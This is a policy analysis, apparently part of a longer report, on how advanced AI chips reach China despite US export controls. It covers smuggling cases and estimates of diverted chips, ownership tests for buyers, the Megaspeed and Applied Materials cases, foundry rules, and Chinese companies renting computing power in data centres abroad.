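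The trade also ran through Taiwan, which BIS had placed in Tier 1 of the AI Diffusion Rule. Taiwanese prosecutors began the island's first formal crackdown on illicit exports of AI hardware shortly before the Computex trade show of 2026, according to Techstrong.it's *Nvidia CEO Huang Urges Super Micro to Tighten Export Compliance* (2026). EconoTimes reports that on 24 August prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers built with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, alleging that 74 of the servers had entered China. The case has yet to produce a verdict, and it is as much a sign of Taiwanese enforcement as of leakage. Leakage may also occur through partners that have prosecuted nobody, because they may not be looking for it.

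### How many chips reached China

Nobody has a direct count of diverted chips. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Its evidence was largely press investigations, resale listings and known cases, so most of the figure depends on how much smuggling the analysts assumed had gone unreported. That assumption also explains why the range is so wide.

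The research group Epoch AI later estimated how much AI computing power had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch looked for evidence both of chips being diverted from the legitimate supply chain and of chips being resold to Chinese customers.

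The two medians look far apart partly because CNAS counted chips of any model over one year, while Epoch added up computing power over several years and expressed it in H100s. Epoch's method counts a B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, as 2.3 H100s and an older A100 as a third of one.

A rough conversion brings the two estimates closer. Suppose that the 140,000 chips in CNAS's median estimate for 2024 were worth about one H100 each, that smuggling before 2024 was negligible, and that every chip smuggled in 2025 was a B200. Epoch's total then leaves 520,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, or about 230,000 physical chips. That would be about 60% more than CNAS's median for 2024, which is plausible growth for a profitable trade that was attracting new sellers. The uncertainty in both estimates is much larger than this difference.

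Court cases give a lower limit on the number of chips diverted. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 spent would have bought 40,000 to 67,000 chips over two years. The $510 million that prosecutors specifically say went to China would be 8,000 to 14,000 chips in about three weeks. An FBI official quoted in the same announcement mentioned only "hundreds of servers", fewer than these prices imply, so the quantities are uncertain even in the best-documented case. The Financial Times, using sales contracts and company filings, found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025.

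These sources are not independent, because analysts use press reports and prosecutions to calibrate their estimates. A newly discovered network therefore raises the estimate even if smuggling has not increased. None of the figures include chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Still, one alleged scheme accounts for tens of thousands of chips, and investigators have probably not found most of the trade, so the low end of the CNAS range for 2024 now looks too low.

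### Nvidia's position

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long denied that there was a problem, telling Bloomberg News in Taipei on 17 May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to Fortune, he argued that Nvidia's newest systems, which combined up to 72 AI chips in a cabinet weighing nearly two tons, were too large to hide in a bag, and that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

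The point about weight was true of the cabinets but mattered little for most of the trade. Nvidia's standard eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms and fits on a pallet, so smugglers can ship it by freight instead of hiding it in luggage. If the Super Micro charges are right, $510 million worth of such servers had left for China in the weeks before Huang spoke.

Nvidia argued in 2025 that building a data centre from smuggled products made no technical or economic sense, because the company services and supports only authorised products. The lack of support may have reduced what buyers would pay, but dealers were still charging 50% more than the American price.

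After the Super Micro indictment, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's remarks on chip smuggling had misled officials deciding whether to license Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Before Computex, Huang publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance.

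In December 2026, after more than 11 hours of closed questioning by members of the House, Jensen Huang acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China (Gioino 2026, *'Troubling and potentially telling'*). Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

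Huang conceded less about Nvidia's own conduct. In his opening statement, he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them. When Warren said the earlier denials had misled investors and the public, Huang replied that they were not lies and that he had believed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under scrutiny for possible diversion, had not diverted chips.

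Nvidia often sells chips to server makers, which sell servers to data centres and cloud companies. It can therefore truthfully say that it never dealt with a smuggler, but its belief about its customers is weak evidence of where the chips went. On 30 November the company announced a new compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes.

Senators of both parties treated chip smuggling as an established fact. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, described smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

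### What the partner governments did

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, after the Khan network's trade in centrifuge parts but before the chip cases. On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry announced that exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin required a permit. It relied on a provision of the Act for goods not on Malaysia's control list, which requires traders to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipment if they know or have reason to suspect that the goods will be misused.

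The permit rule gave Malaysian prosecutors an offence to charge in cases where American law had previously been the only obstacle. It also covered goods in transit, which European governments in the 1980s could often do little about. The rule is weak because it depends on exporters declaring their shipments. A rule like Malaysia's would have required a permit for the servers that left Company-1's warehouse in unmarked boxes, but the people who packed them would not have applied for one.

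Singapore's government said in early 2025 that it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies based there to take account of them. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three of them under Singapore's own criminal law with fraud by false representation. The three allegedly misled the suppliers, Dell and Super Micro, about where the servers would go.

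A fraud charge is a narrower tool than an export control because prosecutors must show that the buyer lied to the supplier. A buyer who makes no promises commits no such fraud, and neither does one whose supplier knows the truth. In the Super Micro case, the alleged organisers included a co-founder of the supplier, and people at the company had allegedly asked for the false documents, so a fraud charge against the buyer would have been awkward.

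Singapore's officials also disputed how much of the trade passed through the country. Customers billed to Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, which many commentators took as a sign of large-scale diversion. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices and that shipments there came to less than 2% of revenue. Both figures can be right, because a billing address reveals little about where chips go. Yet 2% of that year's revenue was about $2.6 billion, about as much as Company-1 allegedly spent over two years, so even a small share could include a large scheme.

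When BIS announced the November 2026 rule, two Singapore ministries said they were talking to affected companies and to American officials, including about "trusted access" for Singapore firms. Singapore neither accepted the accusation nor threatened to resist. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the ministries added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' export controls. Singapore had been slower to offer to enforce American rules itself.

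### The five-country licence requirement

The licence requirement that took effect in November 2026 for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil exempts buyers with American headquarters. BIS said it chose these countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS put the rule into force at once and is taking comments until mid-January 2027.

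The requirement restores a check before shipment. An officer reviewing Company-1's successive applications could have compared its purchases with its data-centre space, and would have had grounds to stop the sales without proving a crime. The requirement also covers re-exports, so sending the servers through Taiwan first would not have avoided the review.

However, Super Micro's compliance team had asked similar questions and received false leases in reply. A licensing office that relies on the applicant's documents, as Japan's did in the Toshiba case, would make such a scheme slower and more expensive, but a well-organised front company could still get through. Smugglers who relabel the goods, as in Houston, would never apply for a licence.

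BIS backed the requirement by warning governments that it will monitor which countries "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower status in the American export control system, or penalties on the foreign companies involved. Like the sanctions threat against Japan and Norway in 1987, this warning should have the most influence on governments with much to lose, such as those of Malaysia and Singapore, whose data centres depend heavily on American technology.

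The rule's summary includes no corresponding reward, such as the Gold Card status of the 1980s, for governments that improve their controls. Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July 2025 and was on the list 16 months later. The incentive to improve controls would be much stronger if Singapore's request for trusted access led to a defined way off the list.

Another objection is that the trade will move to other countries where exports need no licence. These still include India, the Philippines and Mexico, as well as close allies such as Japan and South Korea. Trade with Russia shifted to new routes within months of the European ban, and AI chips are much easier to move than machine tools. The scheme that prosecutors describe began around October 2023, and BIS did not require licences for the five countries until 37 months later. If BIS responds as slowly again, smugglers could use several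 more countries in turn.

Two things may slow smugglers down. The Commerce Secretary's power to designate countries should allow BIS to react faster than it did to Malaysia. A front company also needs a believable use for its chips, and an order for thousands of servers is harder to explain in a country with few data centres than in Malaysia, which has one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in Asia. This pushes smugglers towards large markets that already buy many chips, such as India and Japan, where a diverted order would attract less attention and Washington would be more reluctant to impose a licence requirement.

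The warning to governments may also discourage some from investigating, because a public prosecution is evidence that chips passed through the country. Singapore, which brought the first large case in Asia, is now on the list, though Taiwan, which indicted nine people in August, is not. Officials in a country that has yet to look for diverted chips will have to guess whether prosecuting a case would get their country listed.

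## Subsidiaries and parent companies

The front companies in the smuggling cases allegedly lied about who would use the chips, but an honest buyer can also be a route to a target country. A company registered in Singapore or Seoul may belong to a Chinese group or act for one. If a regime exempts buyers based on where they are registered, that company gets the same terms as other companies there.

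Most foreign subsidiaries exist for ordinary reasons such as tax, hiring and being near customers. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore is not suspicious in itself, so a regime needs a test for when a local firm counts as foreign.

### Four tests and four buyers

Governments can use four tests to decide whether an export needs a licence. The simplest, place of delivery, requires one if the goods are going to the target country. A place-of-incorporation test requires one if the buyer is legally registered there. A headquarters test requires one if the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, has its head office there. An ownership test requires one if restricted owners together hold more than a set percentage of the buyer's shares, usually 50%.

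The table applies these tests to four hypothetical buyers, each ordering AI chips for its own data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. China is the target country, and the ownership test counts all Chinese shareholders' stakes towards a 50% threshold.

| Buyer | Place of delivery | Place of incorporation | Parent's headquarters | Share of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore unit wholly owned by a Chinese parent | No licence | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
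| Singapore firm 49% Chinese-owned | No licence | No licence | No licence, unless the Chinese shareholder counts as its parent | No licence |
| Singapore firm that a Chinese group recently sold to a private owner | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence, unless the new owner is Chinese or holds the shares for the group |
| Malaysian unit of a US company | No licence | No licence | No licence | No licence |

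The delivery and incorporation tests produce the same result for all four buyers. Incorporation is the easiest fact to check, since company registers are often public, but anyone can register a company in a few days. The delivery test would matter only if a buyer later sent the chips on to China, and by then the exporter would no longer be involved.

Any ownership threshold can miss companies that a shareholder with a smaller stake controls. A shareholder with 49% usually controls a company whose other shares belong to many small investors, and it may also appoint the directors, lend the money or be the only large customer. Lowering the threshold to 25% would cover a firm with a 49% Chinese shareholder, but the shareholder could cut its stake to 24%, and exporters would have to apply for licences to supply many ordinary companies with a Chinese investor.

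The firm that changed hands is harder to judge. The Chinese group may have sold it for good, perhaps because export controls had made it less valuable. Or it may have sold the firm to a former manager, lent the manager the money and privately agreed to buy it back. An exporter would see much the same share register in both cases. But if a regime treated every firm sold this way as still owned by the seller, owners would have one less reason to make real sales.

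A regime can combine the tests, as the United States now does for AI chips. Since BIS added Singapore and Malaysia to its licence requirement in November 2026, the first three buyers need a licence and the American company's unit does not. If the same four firms were in Japan, only the wholly owned Chinese unit would need one.

### The headquarters rule and the dispute of 2026

BIS has applied its headquarters rule to advanced chips since November 2023, to stop Chinese groups from buying them through subsidiaries abroad.

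For about a year, companies had reason to doubt whether the rule still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved some chip licence requirements to different parts of the regulations, and BIS stopped enforcing it in May 2025 without issuing a replacement. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), compliance staff at distributors and assemblers began asking whether BIS had also suspended the older controls that the Diffusion Rule had absorbed.

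On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington, alleging that nothing now stopped Chinese companies from getting the best AI chips. BIS responded on 31 May with guidance that companies "must continue to obtain an export license" when the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. Bloomberg then reported that administration officials disagreed about whether their policy had left a gap, and whether suppliers had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

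BIS holds that the requirement has applied continuously since November 2023, which is consistent with its never having announced that Chinese subsidiaries could buy freely. The text of the regulations was less clear. Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring the earlier licence requirements by country group, which would have been unnecessary if the wording had stayed in place.

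The answer matters most for past sales. BIS can fine a company for an unlicensed export without proving intent, so suppliers that sold to Chinese subsidiaries in 2025 could still be fined. Criminal prosecutors have to prove that the seller knew the sale was unlawful, which is harder when officials disagreed about the law. There is no public figure for how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries in this period.

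### The 50 percent Affiliates Rule

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. A listing traditionally applied only to the named legal entity. If BIS listed a Chinese chipmaker, a separately incorporated subsidiary could often keep buying, and if BIS then listed the subsidiary, the group could create another.

The Affiliates Rule, which BIS put into force at the end of September 2025, extended each listing to any company that listed parties owned at least 50%. Exporters had to add holdings together, so a firm in which one listed company held 30% and another 25% came under the rule. They also had to follow chains of ownership. If a listed company owned half of firm A, which owned half of firm B, the rule covered both, although the listed company's indirect stake in B was only 25%. An exporter that could not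 establish who owned the buyer had to apply for a licence or drop the sale.

Exporters complained that ownership records in many countries are incomplete and that researching ownership could cost more than a small order was worth. Large companies and banks had experience with such checks because the US Treasury already applied a 50% rule to its financial sanctions, but many exporters of ordinary components did not.

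The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. China objected strongly and announced wide new controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. After the American and Chinese presidents met at the end of October, each government suspended some of its measures, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce. As of early December 2026, the rule remains suspended and will return in January unless BIS acts again.

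The headquarters rule stops a Chinese group's Singapore unit from buying AI chips even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because it applies whether or not BIS has listed the parent. The Affiliates Rule would cover everything else under US export control, from chipmaking tools to ordinary components, but only when the buyer's owner is on the list. Neither rule automatically covers a firm that is 49% owned by a Chinese group. BIS's November 2026 rule goes a little further. It instructs chip exporters, foundries and data centres to look for any Chinese ownership or control when they check customers under the new remote-access control.

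### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, resembles the third buyer in the table. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had split from 7Road, a Chinese online-game company, in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China.

In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). That same month, American officials visited Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

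BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, with six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say a diversion had occurred. The entry gives "7Road International" as another name for the Singapore and Thai companies.

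Megaspeed denies breaking any export rule. In a December 2025 statement, which China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces in part, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no violation. Nvidia has said an investigation in 2025 debunked the claims. Singapore's police found no offence, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), though inquiries continue. Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Singapore's authorities accuse Huang of playing down her role in the company.

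These accounts are compatible, because BIS needs only a risk of diversion to list a company, and the inspections may have found the chips in place. The Super Micro case shows that a visit can prove little if the buyer prepares for it. Nvidia's decision to stop selling fits poorly with its statement that the claims were baseless, unless it acted only as a precaution. Public evidence does not establish that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

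Neither the headquarters rule nor the Affiliates Rule settled the case. Megaspeed no longer had a Chinese parent if 7Road really gave up the company, and officials had to investigate this one buyer for about two years. Because the Affiliates Rule was suspended, BIS also had to name each related firm. If the rule had been in force, listing the parent would have covered every majority-owned unit, including any that Megaspeed set up later.

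One of the other listed firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*. If so, it already needed a licence for advanced chips under the headquarters rule. The listing extends the licence requirement to all items under BIS's authority, and BIS will apply a presumption of denial to applications.

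Megaspeed also became famous for a scandal in which Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the November 2026 rule the first policy response to that scandal.

### Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary

All four tests check whether a local buyer has a foreign owner. In the Applied Materials case, the owner was American and the subsidiary was in South Korea, an ally, so none of the tests would have flagged the shipments between the two.

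In December 2020 BIS put Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List because of its links to the Chinese military. At a plant in Massachusetts, the Californian equipment maker Applied Materials made ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. In 2021 and 2022 it sent some of these machines to its Korean subsidiary for assembly, and the subsidiary shipped them to SMIC without a licence.

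In February 2026 Applied and the subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million to settle 56 violations. The shipments were worth about $126 million, and BIS imposed the legal maximum penalty of twice their value. The machines were still under American control after assembly in Korea, and any shipment of them to SMIC needed a licence from BIS.

Unlike the chip smugglers, Applied had not hidden its customer behind a front company. It first sent the goods to its own staff in Korea, an American ally, and licensing officials worry least about that kind of shipment. The goods then left from Korea, where American officials do not inspect outgoing freight. A licensing system would have caught the sale only if Applied had requested a licence to supply SMIC.

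The penalty was less than 1% of Applied's annual revenue, but it could still deter a company. If such a machine earns a profit of 30% of its price and the fine is twice the price, the seller breaks even at a 15% chance of being caught and fined. The chance is probably higher than that for an American company with a compliance department, auditors and thousands of employees who might report a violation, but probably not for a small trading company that can disappear.

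### TSMC, Huawei and the foundry rule

A firm can also act for a target-country company without belonging to it. Since 2020 American rules have barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from making them for the Chinese technology company Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found silicon made by TSMC.

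After a die made by TSMC was found in a Huawei processor, TSMC informed the American government. The design matched one that it had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo said that it had never done business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. CSIS estimated that year that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, all of which ended up with Huawei.

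Sophgo had not hidden that it was Chinese, and Chinese designers could lawfully order chips from TSMC that fell below the performance limits. An ownership check would have shown that Huawei did not own Sophgo. The useful facts were what the chip could do and who would put it in a product, and TSMC depended largely on its customer for both, because a foundry can make a chip without knowing what the finished device is for.

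BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) shifted the burden of proof in January 2025. If a foundry makes a logic chip on an advanced production process, at roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, BIS now presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip that needs a licence. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

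- the designer is one that BIS has approved or authorised;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5, and certifies what it can do;
- a packaging company on a BIS list does the packaging and provides a similar certification.

For the last two, the main question is the finished chip's transistor count. The usual limit is 30 billion, and Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. Packagers are well placed to check because they handle the physical chip, and a transistor count is much harder to fake than a customer's description.

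A chip's transistor count does not show who the customer is. Four chips of 25 billion transistors each would pass separately, though together they have more than an H100. A Chinese company could also place the order through a designer it had set up in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule is meant to stop both, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, the foundry can no longer use either certification and only the approved-designer route remains.

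Small designers without BIS approval had relied most on the certifications, so the change will also hurt honest firms in Malaysia or Singapore. South Korea's industry also has a stake, because six of the 24 packaging companies on BIS's list are Korean. A Chinese company could still use a designer in a country the change does not cover, such as India, if it can hide its ownership there. Enforcement is also in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member has called on the government to enforce the due-diligence requirement on chipmakers.

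### Validated end users

The validated end-user programme avoids the problem of ownership by examining the buyer itself. The first five approvals, in October 2007, included SMIC and the Chinese subsidiary of Applied Materials. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020.

GAO reviewed the programme in 2008 and found that an understanding with Beijing let American officials visit Chinese buyers of licensed goods, but did not clearly cover goods that arrived without a licence. Exempting the companies had therefore weakened Commerce's right to inspect them. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until the two governments agreed on visits, which they did in January 2009. The visits still needed Chinese cooperation.

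When BIS opened the programme to data centres in 2024, it required far more from applicants than it had from factories. Applicants had to describe their customers, their physical and computer security and their links to countries of concern, accept visits and report regularly. Officials learn much more from this process than from a company's nationality. But they approve a company based on their judgement at one time, and its customers, managers and owners can change between reports.

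The programme also covered foreign chipmakers' plants in China, the reverse of the Chinese subsidiary's situation in Singapore. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea had large memory-chip factories in China, and TSMC had a plant in Nanjing. All three companies would pass a headquarters test but fail a delivery test, because their machines would be in China. BIS had approved the plants so that allied companies would not lose billions of dollars of investment.

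In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end validated end-user status for Samsung, SK Hynix and the former Intel factory in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought. Their status ended on 31 December, as did that of TSMC's Nanjing factory. BIS said it would license what the factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. It then approved their equipment purchases a year at a time. Annual approval lets officials review the list of machines before they ship and refuse upgrades. But once a machine is installed, preventing its diversion or misuse still depends on a foreign company's control of a factory in China with mostly Chinese staff.

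### Buyers with American headquarters

BIS's five-country licence requirement excludes American-headquartered buyers based on their nationality, without examining each firm. The Malaysian unit in the table therefore needs no licence, while a Malaysian company with a better security record needs one.

This distinction has some justification, because American courts can fine an American parent, seize its assets and imprison its managers, whereas one of the Super Micro defendants is still at large. An American parent therefore raises the trader's loss if caught, but it does little to raise the chance of being caught, since no official reviews the sale beforehand and the required report comes from an exporter that wants to make the sale.

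The smuggling cases give reasons to doubt that an American address or headquarters prevents leakage. The Tampa defendants allegedly bought chips through a property company in Florida, so an American address is not hard to obtain. Super Micro is American, and prosecutors have charged one of its founders. Applied Materials had a genuine American headquarters and a long record of dealing with BIS, but its Korean unit still supplied a company on the Entity List.

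Ownership can also change after delivery. If an American company sells its Malaysian subsidiary to a local investor, the same legal entity may still hold the same chips in the same building. Nothing is shipped, so customs gets no alert, and BIS would have to learn of the sale from the parties or the press. A sale of shares also turned the first buyer in the table into the third.

The exclusion would be safer if the subsidiary itself had to report to BIS each year on its ownership and the number of chips it holds, as approved data centres do. Inspectors could then compare the reported number with the chips they find in the racks. The reports would not be enough to show who was using the chips, because a data centre can remain American-owned while renting its computing power to a customer in China.

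## Remote access through partner data centres

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy an Nvidia B200 can rent time on one in Malaysia or Japan. It signs a lease, sends its data and programs over the internet, and downloads the results. The chips stay in the partner country with the company that lawfully bought them. Export law developed around goods that change hands or cross a border, but in this arrangement only data crosses the border.

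Renting gives the customer most of what it would get from owning the chips. It can train a model abroad and download the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, the weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single hard drive. If the host later cuts the customer off, the customer still has the model.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that firms like Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology groups. An inspector who visits such a data centre may find every chip at its declared address. Megaspeed's claim that its chips passed inspection could therefore be true even if it was a large supplier of computing power to China.

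### Cloud services before the November 2026 rule

In January 2009, long before anyone rented chips to train large AI models, BIS concluded that export controls did not cover the supply of computing capacity over a network. It did so in an advisory opinion, a formal answer to a question about its rules, and repeated the conclusion in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, BIS likewise did not count it as an export when a foreigner ran a program on an American server, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

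In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would not have stopped Chinese customers from renting anything, and it did not cover independent foreign hosts. BIS had not finalized it when President Biden left office a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

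On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a cloud provider if they knew both that the provider would train a model for a company headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau and that the model would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Few exporters would know both before the model was trained. The warning also applied to providers that already had the chips and later used them for such training.

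BIS could also have attached conditions on remote use to its chip licences. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in May that BIS had historically not done so, and suggested that leaving cloud access open might have been deliberate. Open access let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American technology, and left Washington something to restrict later.

A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions of this kind for some licence applications. The recipient of the chips had to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. But these conditions applied only when a licence was needed, and data centres in Japan could receive chips without one, as could data centres in Malaysia at the time.

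Supporters of tighter controls in Congress wanted to give BIS authority over cloud access. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under the 2018 export control law, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by a large majority in January 2026.

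The bill was still not law in mid-November. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese companies were by then trying to reserve computing capacity abroad because they feared the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive would help the bill pass. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) had already reported in August that an American agency was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented chips overseas, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

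### What Chinese companies have rented

Some of the earliest documented rentals were small. In 2024, Reuters found Chinese tender documents showing that Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account, obtained through an intermediary, to use A100 and H100 chips.

Later cases were much bigger. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. In November the Journal traced some 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought them and was renting them to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using Blackwell chips near Osaka through Datasection, a Japanese company. In March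 2026 the Journal described a plan by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through the firm Aolani Cloud.

The table converts these figures into H100s by TPP. It assumes eight H100s per server in the first case and B200s in the others.

| Customer | Place and host | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese company | Malaysia, host not named | 300 servers | About 2,400 |
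| INF Tech | Jakarta, Indosat | About 2,300 | About 5,200 |
| Tencent | Osaka, Datasection | Most of about 15,000 | Up to 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia, Aolani Cloud | 36,000 planned | About 82,000 |

The chips in Osaka were in Japan, which BIS had put in Tier 1 of the AI Diffusion Rule. Regulators concerned only with diversion would have had little reason to worry about Japan.

Megaspeed may have been larger than any of these. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The New York Times had counted roughly $2 billion of purchases a year earlier. The larger figure may include chips that Nvidia never delivered, and neither figure measures how much of the capacity Chinese customers used.

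The totals are largely guesswork. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If these figures are about right, China was renting more computing power in 2026 than smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 660,000 H100s.

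Both forecasts predate the November rule, and nobody can check them against actual usage. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish Chinese customers' usage or, as far as its author knows, report it to the US government.

The reported purposes are commercial. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, most of which had non-Chinese owners. INF Tech works on AI for finance and science. None of these reports describes military use, though a model trained for commercial reasons can serve other purposes once its weights are in China.

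Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle to large training runs on rented chips overseas than the delay in sending data between China and a distant data centre. A reader argued this in a comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, in reply to the view that the delay makes such chips unsuitable. The delay probably matters little because the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, and a company can move a training set without a fast connection, as the engineers with the suitcases did. The limits on user data probably explain why companies have kept some work in China, such as adapting models to a Chinese client's records.

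### The control in the November 2026 rule

The remote-access control, a new section of the export regulations, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the supplier has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives significant computing power to companies covered by the headquarters rule. The limit is 12 million TPP. BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal.

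The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", wherever earlier rules used "AI", so an "advanced SI semiconductor" is an AI chip such as an H100. In a footnote, BIS attributes the change to an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*.

The control applies wherever the data centre is, and partner status does not exempt a host. Unlike the new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, the control has no exclusion for American-owned buyers, so an American cloud company's site in Frankfurt also has to count its Chinese customers.

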